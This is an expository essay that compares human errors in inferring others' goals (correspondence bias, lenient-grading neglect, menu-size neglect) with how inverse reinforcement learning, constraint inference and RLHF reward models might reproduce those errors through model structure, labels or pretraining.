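# Human errors in inferring other people's goals, and whether value-inference systems share them

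## How people and algorithms infer goals from behaviour

Value inference means estimating what a person wants or values from their behaviour, choices or feedback. People do this to one another all day, mostly without noticing. Computer scientists have built algorithms to do it too, because specifying a machine's goals by hand is hard and having it learn them from what people do is often easier. Psychologists have found systematic mistakes in people's inferences, which raises the question of whether algorithms make the same mistakes. Below, "observer" means the person or algorithm making the inference, and "chooser" means the person whose behaviour the observer interprets.

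### A donation under watch

In *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) describe a visitor to a pay-what-you-can museum who puts five dollars in the donation jar while a stern museum guide looks on. They use this case to show why the donation alone can't tell us how generous she is, since a stingy woman who disliked being stared at would have given the money just as a generous one would. The donation depends on both a disposition (a lasting attitude, preference or trait of the chooser) and a situation (whatever outside the chooser makes the action more or less likely), and many combinations of the two would have led to the same donation.

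In their model the two influences add up. Write a for the probability that she donates, d for her disposition and s for the situation:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

The left side is the log odds of donating, which is zero when the chance is 50%. Positive terms on the right raise the chance of giving, and negative terms lower it. A visitor with d = 1 and nobody watching (s = 0) gives 73% of the time. If 92% of such visitors give when the guide is there, s is about 1.5 in the guide's presence.

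An observer has to infer a visitor's generosity from whether they donate. To simplify Walker and colleagues' assumptions, suppose that half of all visitors are generous (d = 1) and half are not (d = −1). With nobody watching, 73% of the first group and 27% of the second donate, so a donor is 73% likely to be generous. With the guide watching, the rates are 92% and 62%, so a donor is only 60% likely to be generous. Psychologists call this drop discounting, which means giving one cause less weight because another is known to be present. A refusal while the guide is watching is much stronger evidence. Only 8% of generous visitors refuse then, against 38% of the others, so a visitor who refuses is only 17% likely to be generous.

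Discounting is rarely complete. Walker and colleagues let dispositions vary on a bell curve, with the average visitor at 0 and about two thirds of visitors between −1 and 1. If a visitor donates without any pressure, the best estimate of their disposition is 0.39. If the guide tried to make the visitor feel guilty about the museum's finances (s = 3), the estimate falls to 0.08, which is still slightly above average because a few people would have refused even then. If the situation discouraged giving, for example because the jar was missing (s = −3), the estimate rises to 0.75.

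### Bayes' rule for goals

The museum calculation is a case of Bayes' rule, which in its general form for this problem reads:

P(goal | action, situation, beliefs) ∝ P(action | goal, situation, beliefs) × P(goal | situation, beliefs)

"Goal" can mean a destination, a taste, a trait or a whole system of values. The prior is how probable a goal was before the person acted, and the likelihood is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. An observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Cushman, in *Computational Social Psychology*, illustrates the prior and the likelihood with a squishy thwack heard from the kitchen. A dropped egg is the best explanation because people often drop eggs in kitchens and a falling egg is likely to make that sound. People often drop bread there too, but it seldom makes that sound, while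 a water balloon would make it but is rarely dropped in a kitchen.

A formula for inferring goals should include beliefs, because people act on what they believe about the world. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, describe someone walking to the office kitchen with a mug. She wants coffee and thinks there is some. An observer who knows that the coffee has just run out can still infer this if he keeps her beliefs separate from his own. Observers usually aren't told what a person believes, so they have to infer the person's goal and beliefs together.

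Most of the difficulty is in the likelihood, because it amounts to a theory of how people choose. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) calls a theory that predicts choices from goals a forward model, and one that recovers goals from choices an inverse model. An inverse model must contain a forward model.

### Inverting a model of choice

Psychologists explain how people infer goals with a model called inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set it out in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, where people watched a dot move through a maze and judged which target it was heading for. The model treats the dot as a traveller planning a route, with a penalty for each step until it arrives, so it usually takes a short route to its target. The probability of a step is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected value,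 so the traveller rarely strays when β is high and wanders when β is low. Bayes' rule is then used to infer the likely target from the observed path. If the traveller goes the long way around a wall with a gap in it, any target for which the gap was a shortcut becomes improbable. People's judgments closely matched the model's predictions.

The conclusions such an observer can reach depend on what the planner allows for. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. A model with a single fixed goal can explain this only as noise (a low β). A model that allows goals to change can explain it as a change of mind, and one that allows subgoals can explain it as a detour to post a letter. All the models that Baker and colleagues tested also assumed that the traveller knew the whole maze, so inferring goals did not require inferring beliefs.

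Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the engineering counterpart. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical description of how good each outcome is for the chooser, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts from observed behaviour and estimates the reward function. Economists have long worked on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both traditions, shows that they reach the same formula for choice probabilities. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a chooser who picks option c from a choice set C, meaning the options she could actually have taken. In its simplest form, with r for the reward function:

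P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C

A chooser who fits this description is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she is more likely to choose better options but not certain to. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, raising β from zero to infinity takes her from choosing at random to always choosing the best option. When two options differ by one unit of reward, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. The 73% also appeared earlier because the museum formula is this same rule with two options, in which giving is worth s + d and keeping the money is worth zero.

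An algorithm can invert the rule by multiplying it by a prior over reward functions, or by searching for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The search may not yield a single answer, because *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that distinct reward functions can produce the same choice probabilities. The rule's denominator also depends on which options the person could have chosen. When a person demonstrates a route to a robot, the robot isn't given a list of the routes she passed over, so the designer has to assume one. Jeon and colleagues warn that this assumed choice set may be wrong and spoil the inference. Once the set is specified, their formula can be applied to many kinds of behaviour. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the formula treats her action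 as a choice between the robot stopping and the robot carrying on.

Preference models, also called reward models, learn from explicit comparisons. They are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread method of fitting chatbots to people's wishes. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a network to give every response a score r, so that the scores predict the marks through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

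P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

The Bradley-Terry model is Boltzmann choice between two options, with β set to 1. The probability that an annotator prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the model as the economists' binary logit. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. Some developers have annotators rank several responses at once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the formula for such rankings reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two responses.

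The maze-watcher, the IRL algorithm and the preference model all use a formula for how someone with given wants would choose, and all infer the wants that make the observed choices probable. Baker's observer assigns a probability to every goal, while an ordinary preference model stores one score per response and no measure of doubt. A language model asked directly what the museum visitor is like fits this pattern more loosely, because nobody wrote a choice formula into it, and any weight its answer gives to the guide comes from training.

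### When a judgment counts as an error

Suppose the visitor was in fact stingy. An observer who put a 60% chance on her being generous made no error, because four in ten watched donors like her are not generous and nothing visible marked her as one of them. Under a test that Walker and colleagues take from earlier work by Morris and Larrick, observers are in error if their mistakes differ from those an unbiased observer with the same information would make. The unbiased observer's inference is the benchmark, and without a stated benchmark we can't tell whether a judgment is an error, even if it turned out to be wrong.

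To define what an observer should infer from someone's behaviour, a researcher has to specify what the observer knows, how common each disposition is, and how strongly the situation influences behaviour. The last assumption alone can determine whether an inference counts as a mistake. For example, researchers who assumed that an instruction to write a political essay fully determines its content counted any inference about the writer's opinion as a mistake. If instructions only make compliance likely, some inference about the writer's opinion is correct.

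An observer can miss the benchmark because he believes the guide hardly matters. He might set s at 0.2 when it is 1.5, then reason correctly from that value. Or he may know how much the guide matters but leave her out of the inference. Both errors can produce the same judgments, but information about how watched visitors behave would correct only the first.

People can fall short of the Bayesian benchmark and still reason sensibly. Cushman describes Bayesian models as the solution of an idealised agent with unlimited cognitive resources, which nobody has. Pöppel and Kopp found that a full calculation over goals and beliefs soon required too much computation, even for small mazes, and that switching between simpler models predicted people's moves better. A bias can also be sensible when one kind of mistake is worse than another. Someone waiting for an important call may keep feeling the phone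 buzz when it hasn't, but checking it needlessly is better than missing the call.

### Structure, data and pretraining

A system could come to repeat a human error by three routes.

The structure route is open when the system's model of choice lacks a variable that the benchmark uses, and people neglect that same variable. Suppose an algorithm estimates d from donations and has no s in its formula. If its data come from watched visitors whose true disposition is 1, and 92% of them give, it will estimate their disposition as 2.4. It will then predict that 92% will still give once the guide has left, when the real figure is 73%. This error can occur even if all the data are labelled correctly, and a million more watched visitors would only settle the estimate more firmly on 2.4. A mismatch between how an algorithm assumes people choose and how they do choose is called misspecification, and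 the structure route is the part of it that coincides with a human blind spot. Fixing a variable at the wrong value has the same effect as leaving it out. A designer can do this with the choice set by assuming that people had more options than they did. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that a constant β does the same with reliability, because it treats every departure from the chooser's real preferences as random noise, including departures that all lean the same way.

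In the data route, the system learns the error from its training labels. Even if the model has every variable it needs, it will reproduce the error if it closely fits the judgments of people who make it. If annotators regularly prefer the answer "she is generous" to the answer "she was being watched", a preference model learns to score the first one higher. These annotators are judging a third person's behaviour. If an annotator in a hurry marks a response she doesn't actually prefer, and the system infers her preferences wrongly as a result, that error belongs under misspecification.

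Horter and colleagues give some evidence that labels can carry errors of judgment into a model. In the Linda problem, one of their examples, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They trained models on comparisons in which the biased answer usually beat the correct one by three to one, and ordinary training drew the models towards the biased answers. Lowering β for comparisons that a second language model had flagged as probably biased reduced the effect. But they assigned the labels themselves, so the experiment does not show how much error real annotators pass on.

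Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and found that real annotators' inconsistencies were biased in particular directions. Collecting more labels does not cancel out such shared errors as it does random ones. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

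Language models may pick up human errors during pretraining, before anyone labels any data. Developers train them on an enormous body of human text, and much of it consists of people explaining one another's behaviour. If those explanations give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances, the model may do the same. So may a preference model, since developers usually build preference models from pretrained language models.

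Two experiments show that biases from pretraining persist through later training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, finetuned each on the other's instruction data, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models with downloadable weights. When the prompt was to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, it took roughly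 100,000 comparisons to bring the two families together, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

I would not lean on either result too heavily for errors about other people's goals.

Neither study traces the biases to particular human texts. The two base models that Itzhak and colleagues swapped differ in architecture as well as training data. Christian and colleagues measured what the models prefer, not how well they judge other people's preferences.

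All three routes can affect a single preference model. An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time: adding the missing variable, having more careful annotators relabel the same comparisons, or repeating the training on a different base model. The set-up may already rule out one route. For example, if a prompt explicitly tells a language model that the guide was watching, an answer that ignores this suggests the error came from the labels or the pretraining text, since the input included the situation.

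## Essays written under instruction taken as sincere opinion

The best-known evidence that people read too much into constrained behaviour comes from an experiment about Fidel Castro. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 psychology students at Duke University an essay of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba and asked them what its author really thought. The essay looked like a political science exam answer, with spelling mistakes and crossings-out, and came with the exam question. Some students saw a question that let the author choose whether to defend or criticise Castro's Cuba, while the rest saw one that told him which to do.

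Students answered by predicting how far the author would agree with ten statements about Cuba. Jones and Harris added up the predictions into a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him), with these averages:

| Who chose the side | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| The instructor | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

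The students made some allowance for the instruction, since the gap halved when the instructor chose the side. But a gap of 21 points remained, and Jones and Harris thought a rational observer would have given the instruction more weight. Psychologists now call this correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a matching disposition from someone's behaviour despite knowing that the situation constrained it.

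The averages don't show how much students disagreed about the assigned pro-Castro essay. The variance of its scores was more than eight times that in any other group. Some students apparently took the essay nearly at face value, while others gave it almost no weight because of the exam question.

Jones and Harris worried that some students had missed the instruction or disbelieved the story, so they ran the experiment again with 97 students. This time the essay was a draft speech for a college debate, and the team's adviser had assigned the side. The students noticed this, rating the assigned pro-Castro debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. They still rated his own views as more pro-Castro than those of his anti-Castro counterpart, at 41.33 against 23.74. Some students had first been required to write an assigned speech themselves, which made no systematic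 difference.

A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches for and against racial segregation. On the tape, the experimenter gave the speaker a list of arguments, so a fluent speech no longer suggested that he had come up with them himself. On a scale from 15 (for segregation) to 105 (against), listeners placed a northern speaker's own opinion at 59.73 if he had to defend segregation and at 89.50 if he had to attack it.

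Jones and Harris saw the obvious objection to calling this a bias, which is that the author could have refused, and even an obedient author chose which arguments to use and how to put them. If he had merely read out a prepared text under very strong constraints, they would have expected students to infer nothing about his views. They still concluded that students found the performance more informative than it was, and the later dispute is largely about whether that conclusion was justified.

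### A replication with 7,000 people

The effect is almost certainly real. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated a version in which the essay was about the death penalty and its writer could not choose a side. The 7,197 participants rated the writer's true attitude from 1 (against capital punishment) to 15 (for it), with averages of 10.98 for the writer of the supporting essay and 4.45 for the writer of the opposing one. That gap is 1.82 times the typical spread of individual answers, a very large effect for social psychology. The median effect across the 28 published findings the project retested was 0.15.

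Participants also expected the authors to keep defending the assigned side if they could talk freely about the subject (the ratings were 10.17 and 4.96). So they seem to have taken the essay as a sign of what the author would do without instructions, which is what an attitude is supposed to predict.

This replication can't show that the inference was too strong. Every essay was written under instruction, so there is no free-choice group for measuring how much participants discounted the assigned essays. Klein and colleagues also did not measure how many writers would have refused. Participants inferred more from essays they found persuasive, which could be a mistake or a sensible guess that people argue better for what they believe.

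The death-penalty version came from Miyamoto and Kitayama, who had found that American students put the two essay writers 7.5 points apart and Japanese students only 2.3. Klein and colleagues reported little variation between cultures across their whole project, but Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, found that the project had little power to detect any. Americans made up 39% of the participants, and most of the others came from universities. Correspondence bias may therefore vary more around the world than the project's results suggest.

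### Distracted observers

An experiment on distraction provides better evidence of an error. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, proposed that an observer first recognises what someone is doing, then infers a matching trait, and only then corrects for the situation. They expected the correction to take more effort than the other steps, so distracting an observer should disrupt the correction but leave the trait inference intact.

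Students at the University of Texas listened to a man reading a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had picked his side at random. Half of them also knew that they would soon have to write and read out a speech on an assigned topic, which Gilbert and colleagues assumed would preoccupy them. On a 13-point scale of the speaker's own opinion, the undistracted students put the two speakers 3.3 points apart (8.7 and 5.4), while the preoccupied students put them 6.4 points apart (10.6 and 4.2). The preoccupied students made less allowance for the assignment, although both groups remembered equally well which side the man had been told to take.

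In a companion experiment, women watched silent clips of another woman who looked anxious in most of them. The subtitles listed bland topics of conversation, such as world travel, for some viewers and embarrassing ones, such as her sexual fantasies, for others. Viewers with nothing else to do rated her a more anxious person when the topics were bland (10.31 against 7.79), as they should, because nothing in the conversation explained her nerves. Viewers who also had to memorise the topics rated her almost the same either way (9.28 against 8.88), even though they remembered the topics better than the others did. Among these viewers, those who recalled the most topics also adjusted their ratings least for the topics.

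The distracted students had a speech to write, but both groups had the same evidence about the speaker's opinion of abortion, so an unbiased observer would have reached the same answer in either group. At least one group was therefore wrong, though the experiment doesn't establish which. Gilbert and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how both could have been wrong. They argue that nobody in a laboratory gives a typed page their full attention, so even undistracted students are slightly busy and correct slightly too little. Each group had only 10 to 13 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

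### Instructions that do not settle the matter

Lee Ross offered the most famous explanation of correspondence bias in 1977. He argued that people mistakenly believe situations have little influence on behaviour and character has a lot, and he called this the fundamental attribution error. If Ross is right, observers would underestimate how many of Castro's opponents would write a pro-Castro essay if an instructor told them to. Gilbert's distracted observers may estimate that number correctly but still fail to use it when judging what the writer believes.

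Morris and Larrick replied in 1995 that the observers may not have been making an error, because instructions don't fully determine what students write. Suppose that half of a class supports Castro, that every supporter obeys an instruction to defend him, and that only 70% of the opponents do. Then 59% of the resulting pro-Castro essays come from supporters, and an observer is right to think the author is slightly more likely to be a supporter. Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and also asked participants for the relevant probabilities, such as how likely an opponent was to write the essay under instruction. The participants' conclusions about the author were consistent with the probabilities they gave.

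Walker and colleagues extended this argument from people who are simply for or against Castro to attitudes and pressures of any strength. They used the log-odds formula from the museum example, which adds situation and disposition. The situational term, s, is 0 when the choice is free and 2 under an instruction to support Castro, so a neutral author given that instruction complies 88% of the time. They assumed attitudes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, wide enough to include many people who would resist.

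Their formula, worked through with these values, gives an unbiased observer's scores on the Castro scale. They can be set beside the Duke students' averages:

| Essay | Unbiased observer | Duke students |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Castro, free choice | about 60 | 59.62 |
| Anti-Castro, free choice | about 20 | 17.38 |
| Pro-Castro, assigned | about 52 | 44.10 |
| Anti-Castro, assigned | about 28 | 22.87 |

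For the assigned essays, the unbiased observer leaves a gap of 25 points and the students left a gap of 21, so on these assumptions the students inferred slightly too little. Their gap would be correct if s were about 2.5, the value at which 92% of neutral authors comply.

Some evidence suggests that real instructions are that weak. In 1980 Sherman told university students to write in support of a controversial campus policy, and fewer than 70% did so. That is close to the 74% of all essay writers who would comply in Walker and colleagues' imagined class, where some people start out firmly opposed. Morris and Larrick's participants assumed that 85% would comply. If their estimate can be compared with Sherman's result, people overestimated the power of an instruction, which is the reverse of what Ross's theory predicts. The comparison is rough because the essays and students were different.

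An observer would be right to ignore an assigned essay almost completely only if nearly everyone complied with such assignments. Walker and colleagues put the threshold at more than 98% compliance, which they describe as a situation about four times as strong as the spread of attitudes. These descriptions match if the spread is 1, because an instruction of strength 4 makes 98% of neutral authors comply. But Walker and colleagues use a wider spread for the Castro essays, and with that spread an observer could still infer about a quarter as much from an essay written under an instruction of strength 4 as from a freely written one. Complete discounting is therefore even harder to justify for the Castro essays, which started the dispute.

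### The mirror image

Ross's theory does not easily explain a result Quattrone published in 1982. He reversed the experiment by telling participants the author's attitude and asking about the pressure on him. Participants read an essay for or against legalising marijuana. Some learned that the author had no prior opinion, and others that he already held the view he expressed. They then estimated whether the researchers had somehow pressed him towards one side. Participants inferred pressure in the direction of the essay even when the author's own opinion was enough to explain what he wrote.

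Walker and colleagues' formula treats character and circumstances alike, so it predicts this result without modification. If people habitually credited character and neglected circumstances, they should have stopped at inferring the author's opinion. Suppose that a museum visitor donates, and an observer doesn't know whether she was under pressure. Suppose also that the possible pressures follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the visitor's disposition is neutral, her donation should raise the observer's estimate of the pressure from 0 to 0.41. If the observer knows that she is generous (d = 1), the estimate should still rise, but only to 0.26. Even generous people sometimes don't donate, and pressure makes a donation more likely, so her donation is still some evidence of pressure. Quattrone's participants likewise inferred less pressure when the author already agreed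 with the essay.

The formula also accounts for an odd finding about weak essays. In 1971 Jones, Worchel and colleagues had people read strong or weak arguments about marijuana. When the author had chosen his side, readers took a weak argument for legalisation as mild support. When an experimenter had assigned the side, they took the same argument as a sign of opposition. A neutral author would have responded to the instruction with a stronger essay, so a weak one suggests that he was reluctant, just as a lukewarm letter of recommendation suggests that its writer has reservations. Readers must have taken the instruction into account to reach this conclusion.

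### What the probabilistic reply leaves open

The reply shows that partial discounting is reasonable, but not that people discount by the right amount. Walker and colleagues deliberately avoid fitting their numbers to the data, because nobody knows how the original participants translated their beliefs into points on a scale. They also change the numbers between experiments, reducing the instruction's strength from 2 to 1.38 and the spread of attitudes from 2.5 to 1 for the weak and strong essays. Partial discounting appears under almost any such choice. It would also appear if observers reasoned perfectly but seriously underestimated the instruction's power, which is the error Ross described. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that building such an underestimate into the model would merely restate the bias in terms of probability.

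The solution is to measure the situation separately from the judgment. Walker and Vul did this in 2021 with a coin-tossing game. One group estimated how many people could throw a coin into various containers, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. A second group watched someone succeed or fail and judged the person's skill. The second group's judgments fitted the first group's estimates of difficulty. This is better evidence than a model with assumed strengths, but the estimates were also opinions, and both groups could have made the same mistake about how hard the throws were.

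Some of Jones and Harris's own data fit the reply less well. In their debate experiment, several speeches gave balanced arguments for both sides, whatever the adviser had asked for. If the instruction was strong, resisting an order to support Castro should be better evidence of hostility to him than obeying an order to attack him. But students rated a debater who was told to support Castro and wrote a balanced speech as more favorable to him (33.00) than one who was told to oppose him and did so (23.74). Jones and Harris took this as a further sign that the students underrated the instruction. An unbiased observer could agree with the students if the obedient speech was much more hostile than the assignment required, and only seven students rated the debater who resisted. Still, the two accounts disagree on this kind of comparison, and Walker and colleagues don't model it.

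They also leave out Gilbert's distracted observers, arguing that such experiments presuppose the bias and don't provide separate evidence of it. That is fair for the undistracted students, but it doesn't explain why a person who remembers a constraint would use it less when she has a speech to prepare.

Walker and colleagues also leave out the quiz game, because their formula covers one person's behaviour at a time. Ross and two colleagues introduced the game in 1977. As Scopelliti, Min and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias*, the experimenters randomly make one person the quizmaster and another the contestant. The quizmaster writes difficult questions from his own knowledge, and the contestant gets most of them wrong. Observers then judge the quizmaster to be more knowledgeable. But nearly everybody knows some things that a stranger doesn't, and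 the quizmaster's role lets him ask only about those things. A few missed questions about the quizmaster's hobbies are weak evidence that the contestant knows less in general.

Scopelliti and colleagues built a questionnaire that measures how strongly someone neglects external demands when judging others. High scorers were more likely to believe coerced confessions and to blame people for harmful accidents. They were also worse at separating a fund's performance from the market's when they chose investments with real money at stake. These links remained after the researchers controlled for intelligence and general decision-making ability. If the usual inference from constrained behaviour were correct, the people who draw it most readily should not also be worse at choosing investments. Making information about the situation easier to process reduced the bias among those most prone to it,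 which fits Gilbert's explanation better than Ross's.

### Applicants from schools with generous grades

Disputes over the Castro essays are hard to settle because no one knows how strongly the instruction influenced what the writers wrote. Lenient grading similarly influences students' grades, but its effect can be measured from the school's records. Moore, Swift and colleagues used this in a series of studies in which people chose between applicants whose schools graded more or less leniently.

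The benchmark requires only simple arithmetic. Suppose that two schools have equally able students and that grades at both have a standard deviation of 0.3. One applicant has a 3.6 from a school where the average is 3.4, and another has a 3.3 from a school where the average is 2.9. The first is 0.7 standard deviations above her school's average and the second is 1.3 above hers, so the second is the stronger applicant despite her lower grade. An evaluator who prefers the first has made a mistake, and no assumption about how many people disobey instructions would justify that preference.

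Evaluators in these studies favoured applicants from the schools that graded leniently. They took a high grade as a sign of high ability and made too little allowance for how easily the applicant had earned it. Swift, Moore and colleagues later found the same preference among experienced professionals and in records of real admissions decisions. The records are weaker evidence than the experiments, because a high average grade at a real school may mean its students are good. An experimenter can rule that out by stating that the schools are equally selective.

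These results show that people sometimes make too little allowance for a situation even when they can see how strong it is. This counts against the view that correspondence bias is only a misunderstanding about benchmarks. Ross's explanation doesn't fit this case comfortably either, since the evaluators didn't have to guess how much leniency raises a grade. The results don't show that the Duke students were wrong about Castro's supporters, because a person may judge the power of an instruction reasonably well and still fail to subtract one number from another when considering grades.

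### A learner with no term for the situation

An algorithm with no s in its formula makes the suspected mistake in a pure form. If museum visitors' dispositions again follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Bayes' rule gives the average disposition of those who donate under a pressure of strength s:

E[d | donated, s] = ∫ d · σ(s + d) · φ(d) dd / ∫ σ(s + d) · φ(d) dd

Here φ is the bell curve and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns log odds into a probability. Integrated numerically, this gives 0.41 without pressure and 0.06 with a pressure of 3, slightly different from the 0.39 and 0.08 that Walker and colleagues print. A learner that omits s reports 0.41 in both cases. It also misreads refusals:

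| What the visitor did | Correct, no pressure | Correct, pressure of 3 | Learner without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Refused | −0.41 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

The learner infers too much from people who give in to the pressure and too little from people who resist it. These errors don't cancel, because 93% of visitors donate under a pressure of 3. If the learner observes a large, ordinary crowd under that pressure, its estimates average 0.36, when the true average is 0.

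The error grows when the learner watches one person for longer. If a visitor donates ten times, each time under the same pressure, the correct estimate is 0.42, so ten pressured donations provide about as much evidence of generosity as a single free one. The learner without s estimates 1.7, which would place the visitor among the most generous 5%. The Duke students halved their inference when they knew about the instruction, but this learner makes no adjustment for the pressure.

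Something similar can happen with a preference model. Developers usually give annotators written guidelines, which may tell them, for example, to mark down any answer that offers medical advice. An annotator who follows this rule may personally prefer the answer she marks down. Her label is still what the developers need if they want a chatbot that follows the guidelines. But if they treat the resulting scores as a measure of what people like, they make the same mistake as a reader who takes an assigned essay for the writer's sincere opinion. A language model can read about the instruction in its prompt, so its failures need a different kind of test. Researchers have given such models versions of the Castro experiment.

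### Inferring the constraint from what people avoid

Adding s to the formula is easy if the data record when the pressure was present. In the same crowd, half of the visitors donate when nobody presses them, and 93% donate under a pressure of 3. A learner given both rates can work out the strength of the pressure from the difference, if the same sort of people came both times.

Often the data contain no such record. A robot may see people walk around a lawn and never see the sign that tells them to keep off it. Algorithms for constraint inference try to recover the missing rule from the demonstrations themselves. In work published in 2020, Scobee and Sastry assumed that the reward function was known and searched for the forbidden places or actions that would make the observed behaviour most probable. Under the Boltzmann rule, a ban removes an option from the choice set and raises the probability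 of everything that remains. (The size of the choice set matters even when nothing is forbidden, as experiments with small menus show.)

Suppose that crossing the lawn is worth 2 units more to a walker than going around it. With β at 1, a walker free to choose crosses 88% of the time, so the chance that ten such walkers all go around is less than one in a billion. Under a ban, all ten are certain to go around. If all ten are seen going around, the algorithm therefore infers a ban, while an ordinary IRL algorithm that can adjust the reward would infer that people enjoy the longer walk.

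The inference works because the algorithm is given the walkers' reward in advance. If it has to learn the reward and the constraint together, the demonstrations may not be enough to tell them apart. In the museum formula, only the sum of s and d affects behaviour, so adding 1 to every visitor's disposition and subtracting 1 from the pressure leaves all the predictions unchanged. Observing more visitors of the same kind under the same pressure can't resolve this ambiguity.

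Demonstrations with varied goals can help distinguish a shared rule from a shared preference. Kim and colleagues (2023) inferred constraints from demonstrations of different tasks under the same restriction. If couriers, joggers and people late for a train all go around the lawn, a rule against crossing it is a better explanation than a shared preference for longer routes. Quattrone's participants had a simpler version of this advantage, because he told them what the author wanted and they had to infer only the pressure the author was under.

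A strict ban poorly describes the pressures in the essay experiments. It allows no exceptions, so the first person who crosses the lawn refutes it. Around a third of Sherman's students did not write what he asked for. A learner that could represent his instruction only as a ban would have to reject it at the first refusal, and might then go back to treating every essay as sincere. If its designer made it assume the ban was real, it would learn nothing from the students who complied, which is the standard by which Jones and Harris judged their own participants. With a finite penalty for disobedience, like the s in the museum formula, it could learn a little from those who complied and much more from those who refused.

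## Choices from small menus taken as strong preferences

A short menu limits a diner's choices but doesn't push her towards any particular dish. If she orders salad when the only other dish is soup, she may like the salad only slightly more. If she orders it from a menu of six, she preferred it to five other dishes and probably likes it a good deal. Observers tend to overlook this difference. Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026), in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences*, demonstrated this in six preregistered experiments with 10,092 adults in the United States.

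The narrator of a video from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes the first experiment, which became the template for the others. Participants read about ordering a side dish in a restaurant from a menu of two or six. Choosers picked a dish for themselves and rated how much they liked it. Observers saw what somebody else had chosen and predicted how much that person would like it. The researchers assigned roles and menu sizes at random. Choosers liked their dish more when the menu had six options, and observers underestimated the difference.

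This design avoids much of the trouble with the Castro essays, for which researchers had to assume a benchmark. Here the benchmark comes from the choosers' own ratings. The effect of the menu is the difference between their average rating after choosing from six options and their average rating after choosing from two.

### What the length of a menu should tell an observer

Simple probability explains why the choosers' ratings rose. Suppose that a diner's liking for each dish is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that she always orders her favourite. From a menu of n dishes, her average liking for the one she orders is:

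E[liking | best of n] = n ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that she likes a given dish less than x. The formula gives these results, with a ten-flavour ice cream shop (one of Hu's examples) for comparison:

| Options on the menu | Average liking for the chosen one | Chance that it is below average for her | Average liking for each rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|
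| 2 | 0.56 | 25% | −0.56 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.6% | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% | −0.17 |

An observer who expects the diner to like the chosen dish equally whatever the size of the menu, say at 0.92, overestimates the liking after a choice from two and underestimates it after a choice from six. He also misses the evidence from the rejected dishes. A choice between two dishes is as much evidence against the rejected one as for the chosen one, but the diner may still quite like a dish rejected from a menu of six.

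Hu applies this to two-candidate elections, where people may vote more out of dislike for one candidate than support for the other. In the table's terms, a quarter of voters would be choosing someone they consider worse than the average politician. Hu suggests that observers who forget how short the ballot was will take votes as signs of strong conviction, and so overestimate how much people on the other side differ from them.

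The exact figures depend on the assumptions. The gap between menus narrows if the diner likes all the dishes about equally, if she sometimes fails to order her favourite, or if the observer already knows how much most people like the dish. The choosers' ratings reflect all of these influences, so they are a better benchmark than the table.

### Observers who know better

The error shrank when observers considered menus of several lengths at once, when the experimenters described the decision as a ranking instead of a choice, and when a prompt made observers recall the number of options before predicting. Hu and colleagues conclude that people understand why menu length matters but usually don't attend to it. In *Choice Context Matters*, a summary from Vanderbilt University, Misbach (2026) quotes VanEpps making the same point.

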